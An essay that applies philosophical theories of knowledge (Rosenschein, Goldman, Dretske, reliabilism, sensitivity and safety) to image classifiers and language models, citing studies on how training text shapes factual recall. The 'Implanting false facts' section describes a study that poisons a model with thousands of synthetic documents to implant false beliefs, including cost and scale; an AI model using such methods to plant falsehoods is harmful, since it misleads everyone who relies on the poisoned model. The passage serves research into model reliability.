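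The definition applies beyond robots. Joseph Halpern presented a general version in 1986, and Rapaport reviewed it for logicians in *Reasoning About Knowledge*. In a network of computers, a global state is a description of the state of every processor. A processor knows p if p is true in all the global states consistent with the processor's own current state. Halpern said this captures much of how engineers reason about such networks, though he wasn't sure it suited human reasoning.

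One reason for doubt is that no person knows all the consequences of what they know. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience, and Halpern discussed three ways to avoid it. Kurt Konolige gave agents an incomplete set of rules for deduction. Hector Levesque separated explicit knowledge, which the agent is aware of, from the implicit knowledge that follows from it. Ronald Fagin and Halpern added a list of sentences that the agent is aware of, and counted an implicitly known sentence as explicit knowledge only if it is on the list. Konolige objected that this agent is still a perfect reasoner, though limited to certain sentences, and that we have no clear reason to think people or computers are like that.

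Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, in *What Can Machines Know?* (1986), see no problem with omniscience as long as we are clear about whose notion of knowledge this is. They call it external, meaning that the designer uses it to reason about the system, and the machine may be unable to answer questions about what it "knows". *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of a textbook on reasoning about knowledge, adds that this notion isn't enough for an agent that has to act on its knowledge, because the agent must be able to compute what it knows. So the definition describes what an outsider could work out from the machine's state, with unlimited time and a full list of the possible situations. This is useful to know about a machine, but it is much less than we usually mean when we say that somebody knows something.

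### Rocks, computer cases and recorders

A more detailed description of a machine's state rules out more situations, so it gives the machine more knowledge. This causes no problem for a detector with two states. But we can describe any object atom by atom, and at that level of detail even a lump of metal may know a great deal.

Flint (2021) ran into this problem while looking for a purely physical definition of knowledge in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on an AI safety research forum. The opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, explains the motive for seeking such a definition. If a robot vacuum cleaner had come to know a lot about the people it lived with, its owners might want to find that out by examining its internal workings, since its answers could be deceptive.

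One of Flint's candidate definitions of knowledge was mutual information. Suppose a computer uses a camera to find an object in a shipping container and record its location, and this is repeated many times with the object in different places. If there are eight equally likely places and the computer always succeeds, its memory contains log2 8, or 3 bits, of information about the location. But light from the object also hits the computer's case, where it excites electrons and breaks chemical bonds. Over time, these tiny changes also carry a lot of information about the object's location, so defining knowledge as mutual information would imply that the case knows where the object is.

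Some readers thought this example did not rule out mutual information. One pointed out that many other things we are uncertain about also disturb the case. Let A be 1 if the object is in the left half of the container and 0 if it is in the right half. Let B be a random bit set by stray light and heat, and let the mark on the case be 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. If B is as random as a coin toss, the mark is 1 half the time wherever the object is, so it carries no information about A. On Rosenschein's definition the case knows nothing about A either, since both marks are possible with the object in either half. But anyone who knew B could work out A exactly from the mark. The reply works only to the extent that the disturbances are unpredictable, and light leaves a perfectly readable mark on photographic film.

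Another reader suggested measuring less precisely. The information in the case depends on minute differences between its atoms, so a coarser measurement would miss it. The computer's record would survive, because a memory cell holds the same bit even if a few electrons move. It would then be natural to say that the case knows the location under an atomic description but not under an ordinary one. A third reader accepted this, and also that a rock described in enough detail knows a lot about human affairs.

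Self-knowledge causes a different difficulty. Any object has the maximum possible mutual information with itself, so a rock is a perfect map of itself. A computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope seems to learn something, yet its mutual information with itself cannot increase. Similarly, in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's logic, every part of a machine automatically knows what state it is in.

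Flint tried to repair the definition with what the posts call digital abstraction layers. Such a layer sorts an object's detailed physical arrangements into groups so that the present group is enough to predict the next one. A computer's memory cell can hold its electrons in a huge number of arrangements, but predicting what the computer does next only requires knowing whether the cell is "high" or "low". Sorting the arrangements by whether the number of electrons is odd or even would not help. Flint then proposed counting only the mutual information between these groups and the rest of the world. This deals with the computer case, whose scattered marks don't form such a layer. It also lets the computer with the microscope learn about itself, as its memory comes to match its detailed physical structure, while the rock learns nothing.

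A definition based on mutual information doesn't handle data recorders well. Suppose one computer stores every picture from a camera, and another uses the same pictures to build a model of its surroundings and then deletes them. Processing the pictures can't add information about the outside world, and it usually loses some, so the recorder has at least as much mutual information as the computer with the model, and usually more. But if a robot vacuum cleaner replaced its stored video with a sophisticated model of human psychology, we would hardly say that it now knew less about its owner. Rosenschein's definition leads to the same result because it counts a machine as knowing everything that follows from what it knows. On that definition, a memory card that holds a year of pictures of the branch already knows which day was busiest for birds, even if nobody ever looks at the pictures.

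Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but must also be useful and accessible. A reader proposed that information is accessible, relative to a goal, when it makes the system better at reaching that goal. Flint liked this but replied that it requires defining a goal in physical terms. Later in the series, Flint tries a definition based on action. Another approach is to ask what information a decoder of limited power could extract.

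### What a trained network knows

The image classifier produced its "bird" pattern for 1,000 pictures, 50 of which showed no bird. If even one of those 50 comes from a situation on the list of possible situations, a classifier in that state never knows that there is a bird, much as the pattern never carried that information on Dretske's definition. The classifier does know that there is either a bird or something else that produces the pattern, but nobody has a complete list of those other things.

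We could instead describe the network's state by its exact activations, which differ for almost every picture, rather than by the broad pattern. Suppose one of the 50 errors was a picture of a dead leaf, and no possible picture of a bird would have produced exactly the same activations. Then those activations occur only when there is no bird. On Rosenschein's definition, the network knows that there isn't a bird on the branch, even though it outputs "bird".

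Under this definition, the network knows too little if its state is described broadly, and it knows things that its own output contradicts if its state is described exactly. An intermediate description might give more sensible results, but the definition provides no way to choose one. Flint's abstraction layers don't help much, because the digital layer of the computer running the network includes every bit of every activation.

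The other obvious remedy is to tolerate some error. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, developed a version of the theory in which a state only has to make a condition probable. Rosenschein and Kaelbling report that this breaks the rule that combining two parts never loses knowledge. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 pictures were taken in fog, and 40 of those 50 show no bird. Given the "bird" pattern, the probability of a bird is 95%. If a fog sensor also detects fog, the probability is 10 out of 50, or 20%. A designer can no longer build the parts separately and trust that what each one indicates will still hold when they are combined. To solve this, Rosenschein and Irani had the designer state limits within which the probabilities must stay, whatever the other parts indicate.

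Robot designers could write down which situations were possible and derive the circuit from that description, but nobody does this for a trained network. Good results in training and testing do not prove how the network will behave in possible situations that the examples left out.

For the language model, we can't easily decide which situations should be on the list. If Canberra is the capital of Australia in all of them, the definition implies that the model knows this fact, but also that the bird detector and a light switch know it. To avoid this result, we have to include situations in which Australia chose a different city. We then have to work out what people would have written in those situations, and whether a model trained on that writing could still answer "Canberra".

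## How the fact must cause the internal state

If Australia's government had stayed in Melbourne, where it sat until 1927, encyclopedias would name Melbourne as the capital, and a model trained on them would very likely answer "Melbourne". So the fact affects the answer through a long chain of causes. Many externalists think that knowing a fact requires a causal chain of some kind, and that having the information available isn't enough. Suppose an unopened letter on your desk says that your cousin has had a girl, and you believe she has, but only because you dreamt it last night. Your belief is true and the information is in the room, but you don't know that she had a girl, because the letter played no part in causing your belief.

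### Goldman's causal theory

Alvin Goldman worked out this idea in *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967). On his theory, a person S knows that p if and only if the fact that p has an appropriate causal connection with S's believing that p. Appropriate connections include perception, memory, and a trail of evidence that S correctly traces back to the fact.

In one of his examples, a man sees solidified lava across the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the eruption left that lava there, he knows that the mountain erupted. But suppose someone removed all the lava, and a century later someone else, who had never heard of the eruption, spread new lava there as a hoax. The man's belief is still true and his evidence looks the same, but the eruption didn't cause his belief, so he doesn't know. According to the theory, Gettier's Smith doesn't know either, because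 the coins in his own pocket played no part in causing his belief about the man who would get the job.

Goldman also argues that he still knows Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809, even though he has forgotten that he read it in an encyclopedia. His reason is that memory connects his present belief to the fact. By this reasoning, a language model wouldn't have to keep any record of its sources to know about Canberra.

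But Goldman also required that the reader, when first reading the date in the encyclopedia, correctly infer that its writer believed the date and believed it because it was true. A pupil makes roughly this inference when trusting a teacher. A training step only has to adjust the weights to make the next token more probable, which doesn't require inferring who wrote the sentence or why.

### The coded knock

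Dretske drops that demand. For him, knowledge is belief caused or sustained by information, and the knower needn't work out where the information came from. He then has to explain how information can cause anything, since sounds and light seem to do the causing.

His answer is that the properties of the signal that carry the information must be the ones that produce the belief. Suppose you and a friend have agreed on a signal of three quick knocks, a pause, then three more. If that pattern makes you believe your friend has arrived, the information has caused your belief. The knocks also rattle the windows, but any equally loud knocking would have done that, so the information didn't cause the rattling. If any knock would have convinced you that your friend was there, and other people sometimes knock, then you don't know that your friend has come, even when you hear the right code.

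The word "sustains" covers a belief held before the information arrived. Someone who has a hunch that the friend is at the door, then hears the code and relies on it, knows from that point on that the friend is there.

An image classifier can fail this condition even when the picture shows a bird. Suppose most birds in its training pictures appeared against open sky, and the network learned to respond to the sky. A new picture shows a beak and feathers that only a bird would have produced, so it carries the information that there is a bird. But the blue background causes the network's "bird" pattern, just as any knock would convince the person in the earlier example.

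Dretske's other example shows how a belief can be knowledge without itself carrying the information, as long as the signal that caused it on this occasion did. A gullible man will believe you if you tell him there are three elephants in your backyard, so his belief is a poor guide to whether they are there. But if he walks round and sees them, he knows they are there.

The error-prone classifier's "bird" pattern doesn't carry the information that there is a bird, because some pictures without birds also produce it. A clear picture of a bird might carry that information, though, and then the network could know about that bird despite its mistakes on other pictures. But the gullible man has two routes to his belief, hearsay and eyesight, and eyesight is a good one. If a dead leaf and a sparrow produce the pattern through the same brown outline, the network has only one route, and the outline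 doesn't carry the information in either case. To find out whether the network has a good route, we would have to identify which features of the picture cause the pattern.

### Facts that don't cause beliefs

Some facts that people seem to know can't have caused anyone to believe them. For example, people already know that a total solar eclipse will cross Sydney in July 2028, though it hasn't happened yet. Goldman allowed for such cases by letting the fact and the belief share a cause. If a friend tells you on Sunday that he will go into town on Monday, his intention causes both your belief and his trip. Similarly, the motions of the Earth and Moon are a cause of both the eclipse and the astronomers' tables. This extension seems reasonable, but it gives up the simple idea that the fact itself causes the belief.

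The causal theory needs a larger concession to cover general truths. Particular deaths have led people to believe that all humans are mortal, but the general fact isn't an event that could cause the belief. Goldman stipulated that if one fact is logically related to a second, and the second causes a third, the first counts as a cause of the third. This lets the theory count the belief as knowledge, but the connection is weak, because people would have seen the same deaths and formed the same belief even if one unknown person were immortal.

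Mathematical knowledge is an even harder case, because numbers don't cause anything. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1973 that if knowledge requires a causal connection, it's hard to see how anybody knows anything about numbers. Goldman had limited his theory to empirical knowledge, and Dretske limits his further, to perceptual knowledge of things that could have been otherwise, such as that this animal is a dog. So we can't use a causal condition to decide whether a model knows that 7 is prime.

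Taken strictly, Dretske's limits also exclude facts about Canberra, since the model has never perceived the city. To apply his account, we have to extend it along a chain in which each link passes on the information from the one before.

### The chain from the capital to the answer

The table follows one such chain for the language model.

| Link | What happens | How the dependence on the fact can fail |
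|---|---|---|
| Fact to witness | Parliament moves to Canberra, and officials and reporters see it there | The witness is mistaken |
| Witness to text | Witnesses write it down, and other writers repeat it | People write down myths, jokes and fiction |
| Text to training example | Developers collect the text and cut it into tokens | The collection leaves out a correction or contains only old pages |
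| Training example to weights | Training makes "Canberra" more probable after certain words | The fact appears too rarely, or later training undoes the change |
| Weights to activations | A prompt about Australia's capital leads the network to represent Canberra | The wording doesn't bring up the fact, or a false claim in the prompt displaces it |
| Activations to answer | A program picks the next token from the probabilities | The program happens to pick an unlikely token |

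People who learn from testimony depend on the first two links just as much, and philosophers have long disagreed about how far a hearer may rely on them. Followers of David Hume hold that a hearer needs evidence that speakers of this kind are usually right, while followers of Thomas Reid hold that a hearer may trust a speaker unless there is some reason for doubt. On either view, a pupil shouldn't believe a teacher known for making things up. A pupil can also ask the teacher questions, unlike a model in training, which has no control over the sentences it receives.

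A model can give false answers even when every link after the second works well. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models learn false answers from human writing and larger models learn them better. Those models are old now, but it is still true that if most of the text on a question is wrong, copying it more faithfully makes the answer worse.

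### How text changes the weights

A single training sentence about Canberra usually has little effect on what a model learns. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares six saved stages in the training of OLMo, a language model with publicly available training text. The more often a fact appeared in the text, the more likely the model was to recall it, and each tenfold increase in appearances brought a roughly similar gain. This relationship appeared early in training and grew stronger. In *LMEnt* (2025), however, frequency alone did not explain when models learned and forgot facts.

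In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts so that they could control exactly how often each one appeared in training. One was that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed documents paraphrasing each fact into the text used to train new models. The models' accuracy was about chance on facts that never appeared. It rose with the number of appearances, quickly at first and then more slowly.

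The same experiment shows how strongly the weights depend on the form of the text. Gaber and colleagues trained models on two languages at once, with each fact appearing 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. In a small English and Arabic model, reading a fact in one language helped the model recall it in the other only 0.9% as much as reading it in that other language did. In a model about twenty times larger, the figure was 5.9%. They also trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to the tokens, and found no transfer between the copies. A person who reads in French that Canberra is the capital can normally say so in English. These models had to learn a fact almost separately in each language, although the same fact would be the source of the sentences in both.

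Updating a finished model is difficult too. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), further training on changed facts about well-known entities produced gains that soon faded, and some changes to rarer entities were never learned. One small model was trained on the same documents 100 times. Its predictions of the text improved and then levelled off, while its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. So a model might predict the text of reports about a country's new capital very well and still not retain the fact.

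Frequency counts alone can't show that the training text caused the recall, because famous facts differ from obscure ones in many other ways. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) went back to early checkpoints of OLMo 2, replaced some documents and repeated that part of the training. They looked at facts that the model had originally learned during that part, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Replacing every document that mentioned both terms of a fact, such as Paris and France, lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either term, the model didn't learn the facts during that part of the training. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case, which rules out general damage to the model as the explanation. The stronger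 intervention, however, replaced between 17% and 44% of all the documents.

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, got a similar result by a different method. They trained an English model further on Persian text, then tested it in Persian on 500 facts, with five possible answers to each. It chose correctly 46.6% of the time. When they deleted every Persian sentence that contained both the subject and the answer before training, it scored 40.0%. When they deleted every sentence that contained the subject, it scored 32.4%. Deleting a similar amount of other text made no real difference. They suspect that models pick up facts across sentence boundaries. An article about Australia might say "Parliament has met in Canberra since 1927" without repeating the country's name, so a search for sentences with both names would miss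 it.

Oji and colleagues also found something close to believing any knock. Those scores come from tests with difficult wrong answers. For an Iranian's place of birth, for example, the alternatives were other Iranian cities. With random wrong answers, the score of the model that had seen all the Persian text rose from 46.6% to 61.6%. A model can often pass the easier test by matching a Persian name with an Iranian city, without using anything it has read about that person. The answer is then correct, but the model got it from the name, even if the training data also states the fact. This kind of shortcut would probably give the wrong answer for Canberra, since Sydney is larger and more famous.

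### Tracing an answer to its sources

Ideally, we could take the model's answer and find the documents that produced it. The direct way would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, which would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. For a training example z and a question-and-answer pair q, the score is

influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

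Here g(z) is the gradient for z, a list of how much a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on z, and g(q) is the same for q. H describes how the average error curves as the weights change. Roughly, z scores high if training on z would move the weights in the same direction as training on q. A high score predicts that the model would give the answer a lower probability if z had been left out of training.

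In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the high-scoring examples are the relevant ones. They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that supported certain facts. This left 261 facts that the first model had learned and the second had not, so the removed sentences were plausibly why the first model learned them. They applied three versions of the method to the first model. Even with the best version, at most 26% of the ten top-ranked sentences for a fact mentioned both things the fact connects.

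Most of the rest were not random. For one version of the method, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two, such as Paris but not France. Others were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues partly blame the way they scaled the scores, which favours very short sentences. But the results Nadkarni and colleagues got by replacing documents suggest that some of these sentences may have helped. The models were also small, and the estimates rest on mathematical assumptions that usually don't hold for neural networks. Sindlinger and colleagues also review earlier work on much larger models, in which a document supporting the fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

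So we can't yet trace the answer "Canberra" back to a particular atlas. This doesn't by itself count against the model, because people usually can't trace their own beliefs to a source either. But it means our evidence for the causal condition comes mostly from experiments that change the training text, rather than from tracing individual answers.

### Implanting false facts

Training can also give a model a belief-like state that no fact caused. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this for 24 false claims, usually in a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents set in a world where the claim was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

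One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained model repeated the false temperature and also used it in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. It still asserted most of the claims when the researchers told it that it had been trained on something false and asked for its real view, and when another model argued against it for several turns. It generally adopted the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens.

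Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, invented ones, or nobody in particular, and found no clear difference in the effect on the model. A human reader, by contrast, would have a reason to doubt a baking institute's advice after learning that the institute didn't exist. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. The effect depended much more on whether the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim clearly. An earlier study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can learn to favour sources that look reliable, so the source may matter more in some kinds of training.

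Some claims were harder to implant. The model was much less consistent about the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which it used to solve physics problems but identified as false when asked to criticise a text. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training was a good predictor of whether implanting it would work. So the rest of what a model has learned offers some protection against a false document, but little against a plausible falsehood on a subject that few other texts cover.

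These experiments show that the model's state depends on the text, and on the fact only as far as the text does. This doesn't show that models know nothing. A pupil who grew up with forged atlases would also have false beliefs, but ordinary pupils still learn geography. An impostor who had learned the code could fool you at the door, but if nobody is trying to, you can still know that your friend has come. What matters is whether forgery is a relevant alternative, which varies with the subject. Nobody has much reason to flood the web with false claims about Australia's capital, but somebody might do so to mislead people about a disputed massacre or a company's safety record. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of writing the documents for one claim at about $80.

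### From the prompt or from the weights

Even if a model has stored the fact about Canberra, it may not have used it to produce a particular answer. The user may have pasted in an encyclopedia article, and the model may have copied the name from there. Both routes can produce "Canberra" and both trace back to the fact through some text, but only recall from training depends on the fact being stored in the weights.

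Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell the two routes apart in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could supply a name from the passage without seeing it. If it could, they removed the name, so a correct completion had to come from the weights. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so a correct completion had to come from the prompt. This gave them roughly 25,000 labelled examples per model. The best probes scored 0.95 to 0.96 on new examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages scored about 0.65, so the answer could be predicted only partly from the wording.

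In this training set, the model's familiarity with the name always coincided with the name's absence from the prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting either one instead of the route. Brink and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities. When they paired a question the model could already answer with an irrelevant passage, the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights, so it was not just detecting the presence of a passage. When the model could answer from memory and the passage also contained the answer, the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the prompt, so it was not just detecting a familiar fact.

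They also placed the correct answer in a passage unrelated to the question. The simpler kind of probe then scored only 0.72, and a more complex one fell to 0.54, close to chance. The probes were evidently responding partly to the presence of the answer in the prompt, which makes the 87% hard to interpret. If a user pastes in an article about Australia and the model has also stored the fact, a result of "from the prompt" could mean that the model took the name from the article, or only that the article contained the name.

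## Reliable processes and truth-tracking

A fact can cause a belief in the ordinary way and the believer may not know the fact. Goldman's causal theory couldn't explain this, and nine years after publishing it he replaced it with a theory based on reliability. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes a man called Henry, who is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son. Henry has excellent eyesight, sees a barn in full view and says "That's a barn." Most people would say he knows it's a barn.

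Now suppose that, unknown to Henry, the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He hasn't passed any yet, and he is looking at a real barn, but he would also have taken a fake for one. Most people would now hesitate to say he knows it is a barn. Yet the barn caused his belief in the same way in both versions, and he had the same evidence.

Goldman's explanation is that knowing requires telling things apart:

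S knows that p only if S can discriminate the actual situation from every relevant possible situation in which p is false.

It was always possible that Henry was looking at a fake, but the fakes nearby make that possibility relevant. Goldman asks whether it would also be relevant if the only fake barns were in Sweden, and he doesn't settle the matter. He is inclined to think that the meaning of "know" doesn't fix a single list of relevant alternatives.

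The bird classifier can be in Henry's position. Suppose a neighbour hangs plastic birds in the tree, and the classifier labels them "bird". When a real robin lands, it produces the activation pattern in the usual way, but on Goldman's account the classifier doesn't know that there's a bird. It may have known this about another robin the day before, when the plastic birds weren't there, even though its weights were the same. So to find out whether a network knows something, we need to study its surroundings as well as the network, and check whether they contain anything it would mistake for the real thing.

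### Process reliabilism

In 1979 Goldman proposed a more general theory, process reliabilism, under which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Perception and memory usually produce true beliefs, while guesswork and wishful thinking often produce false ones. Reasoning needs a separate rule, because even good reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives Goldman's rule, which requires that the reasoning usually lead from true premises to true conclusions and that it start from justified beliefs.

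A language model's training is a little like this kind of reasoning. It's fairly good at producing true answers from true text, which is why it works for Canberra and works badly for popular misconceptions. The comparison is loose because the model didn't already believe the training text.

Goldman doesn't require perfect reliability. He left the threshold vague, but it is well above one half. When the classifier produces its "bird" pattern, there is a bird 95% of the time. That may be enough for Goldman, but it doesn't meet Dretske's definition. Goldman also said that a justified true belief may still not be knowledge. For example, a very reliable process produces the belief that your lottery ticket will lose, but that belief may not be knowledge even if it is true.

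A process can also be reliable without a long record of success. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, argues that a thermometer can be reliable when it has just come off the assembly line. Reliability depends on how often the process would get things right across a wide range of situations of the kind we typically encounter, so a thermometer can be reliable even though it would fail on the sun. Similarly, errors in fog count against the bird classifier's reliability if it is used in a foggy valley, but not if it is used in a desert.

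### Sensitivity and safety

Other philosophers ask whether the particular belief could easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* compares the two best-known conditions of this kind, sensitivity and safety. Robert Nozick proposed sensitivity in 1981, and Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard have defended versions of safety.

- Sensitivity: if p were false, S would not believe that p, using the same method.
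- Safety: in nearby situations where S forms the belief that p in the same way, p is true.

Sensitivity and safety consider different situations, though they look like the same claim turned round. Sensitivity is about the nearest situations in which p is false, however far away those are, while safety is only about nearby situations, meaning ones that could easily have come about.

Let's treat the networks' internal states as beliefs for now. Suppose there's a robin on the branch and the classifier produces its "bird" pattern. If the robin hadn't been there, the branch would have been empty, and the classifier doesn't produce that pattern for empty branches. So its belief is sensitive. But suppose it's autumn, and dead leaves of a shape the classifier mistakes for a bird often get stuck on that branch. Then it could easily have formed the same belief and been wrong, so its belief isn't safe.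 Henry's belief isn't safe either, because he could easily have been looking at a fake barn.

A belief can also be safe without being sensitive. In Sosa's example, someone drops a bag of rubbish down a chute, as they often do, and believes it will land in the basement. They would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, so the belief isn't sensitive. But if the chute is in good order and the bag could not easily have snagged, the belief is safe. Most people would say the person knows where the bag is going.

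The language model's belief about Canberra is similar. The model would have answered differently if Australia had chosen another city a century ago, but not if Australia had moved its capital last week. The belief is sensitive only if the first situation is closer to ours than the second. If the closest situation is the one that shares our history for longest, the second is closer and the belief isn't sensitive. It is still safe, because Australia isn't close to moving its capital. If knowledge requires sensitivity, then, a model that has finished training may know very little about anything that could have changed since. If it requires safety instead, the model can know facts that rarely change.

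Safety gives the more plausible answer here, since people who last read about Canberra a year ago are in the same position. Sensitivity has other problems. Suppose Smith sees Jones, who is six foot ten, and believes that Jones is at least six feet tall. If Jones were half an inch under six feet, Smith might well have believed the same thing. The belief isn't sensitive, but surely Smith knows. A defender of Nozick can reply that Smith would be using a different method to judge a borderline case than to judge a very tall man.

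John Greco raised a problem for safety by asking whether it requires a belief to be true in most nearby situations or in all of them. If most are enough, you can know that your lottery ticket will lose. If it must be true in all of them, a single nearby situation in which the bag snags would mean that the person doesn't know it will reach the basement. Pritchard accepts this, but says that no such situation is nearby in the original story, and that if one were, it might be right to say that the person doesn't know.

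Nozick also required adherence, which means that S would still believe that p in slightly different circumstances where p is still true. This is easy to test on a language model by rewording the question. A model that answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another fails adherence, even if "Canberra" is right.

### Truetemp and the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour objected that a process can be reliable without giving a person any right to trust it. His example is Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance and no evidence for or against having it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true, but holding it seems irrational to BonJour.

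In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, doctors operating on Mr Truetemp for another reason put an accurate thermometer in his head. The device keeps giving him correct beliefs about the temperature, and he has no idea why he has them.

Goldman's partial answer was that a belief isn't justified if the person has another reliable process available that would have led them to give it up. This rules out justification for a clairvoyant who has read good scientific evidence against clairvoyance, but not for Norman, who hasn't read any.

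Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by consulting mental lists of good and bad processes. Clairvoyance resembles processes on the bad list, so we call Norman's belief unjustified even when we know from the story that his power is reliable. This may well explain our reaction, but it doesn't show whether the reaction is correct. People might react the same way to a neural network simply because it's unfamiliar.

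Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, and whose workings the person can't introspect. Vision meets this condition, unlike the thermometer a surgeon implants in Truetemp. A trained network arguably comes closer to meeting it than Truetemp does, because the network learned its abilities from examples, within a structure its designers fixed in advance. A fact that an engineer inserted by editing a few weights would be more like the thermometer.

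One can also accept that Norman and Truetemp know. This is easier than accepting that their beliefs are justified, since a belief held blindly hardly seems justified. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, grants that language models transmit information reliably but holds that knowledge requires more than this, namely reflection on reasons.

### Which process?

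Richard Feldman and Earl Conee raised a different objection, called the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) describes a woman called Smith who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The events that lead to her belief happen only once, so they don't have a success rate. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and these events belong to many types. Smith is forming a belief by sight, identifying a tree from the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since there's a pane of glass in the way. People are usually bad at identifying trees behind solid obstructions.

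The same problem arises for a language model. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Palau, an island country in the Pacific, and the model correctly answers "Ngerulmud", which is a tiny settlement. These figures are invented:

| Type of process | Correct answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| Answering questions | 85% |
| Answering questions about capitals | 98% |
| Answering questions about rarely mentioned towns | 40% |

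All three rows describe the process that produced this answer. If we use the second row, the model's belief comes from a very reliable process, but if we use the third, the process is wrong more often than right. We could combine the two and look only at capitals that are rarely mentioned towns, which might give an accuracy of 70%. But we could then separate the Pacific islands from the rest, and keep narrowing the group until only the question about Palau is left and the accuracy is 100%.

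Conee and Feldman require that a solution choose the type by a general principle, give sensible verdicts, and avoid bringing in another theory of justification. Choosing the type "belief based on adequate evidence" would fail the last requirement. They conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

Alston answered that psychology fixes the type. When Smith forms her belief, her mind responds to some features of what she sees and ignores others. It is carrying out a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule from inputs to outputs, and the relevant type includes every process that carries out that function. Conee and Feldman reply that several functions are at work at once. Similarly, a pot of water boiling at sea level is an instance of water boiling at sea level, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and all of these descriptions are physically accurate.

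We know exactly what function a neural network computes, but we still have to decide how much of it to count as the process that produced an answer. If we count the whole network, every answer comes from the same type of process, and a wild guess about a village would be as well justified as the answer about Canberra. If we count only the exact activations that the prompt produced, the process normally recurs only when the same prompt does, and it always leads to the same answer probabilities. A lucky guess about an unchanging fact would then come from a perfectly reliable process.

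Conee and Feldman give an example in which a narrow type leads to a bad result. Jones thinks that the magic number for elms is nine. He counts the distinctive notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm. As it happens, only elms have leaves that look exactly like this, so a type that includes only beliefs with exactly these causes is perfectly reliable, even though the method is ridiculous. Examining a network's computation could reveal a method like this, but to count that against the network's answer, we would need a broader type that includes beliefs about other leaves, on which the method goes wrong.

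Knowing the computation helps rule out some types. If nothing in the input indicates the day, "answering on a Wednesday" is irrelevant. James Beebe proposed choosing among the remaining types by dividing them until further division makes no difference to accuracy. For language models, we would certainly divide by how often a fact came up in training, since this affects recall. But Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson have argued against Beebe that the dividing may not stop until every type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Complete access to a network makes this problem worse, because the activations for right and wrong answers will nearly always differ in some way.

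So the exact computation doesn't determine which type to use. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer can still choose a sensible type, such as answers about facts that came up rarely in training. They can do this without knowing whether the answer is right, and the type gives some indication of how likely the model is to be wrong.

### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect errors about rare facts. It considers facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays. Knowing a thousand other birthdays doesn't help you work out the next one. The paper proves a lower limit on how often a model will give false answers to questions about such facts after the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text.

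The idea comes from a statistical method that Alan Turing devised. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and five of them belong to species that appear in the record only once. The method gives about a 5% chance that the next bird will belong to a species that isn't in the record. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others that people might ask about probably don't appear at all. The model can memorise a birthday it has seen once, but it will get the unseen ones wrong if it tries to answer.

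If every question has the same number of possible wrong answers, W, the result is that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question is answered nowhere else in the data. Suppose there are 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.2. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. The model will give false dates at a rate of at least 0.18 − δ.

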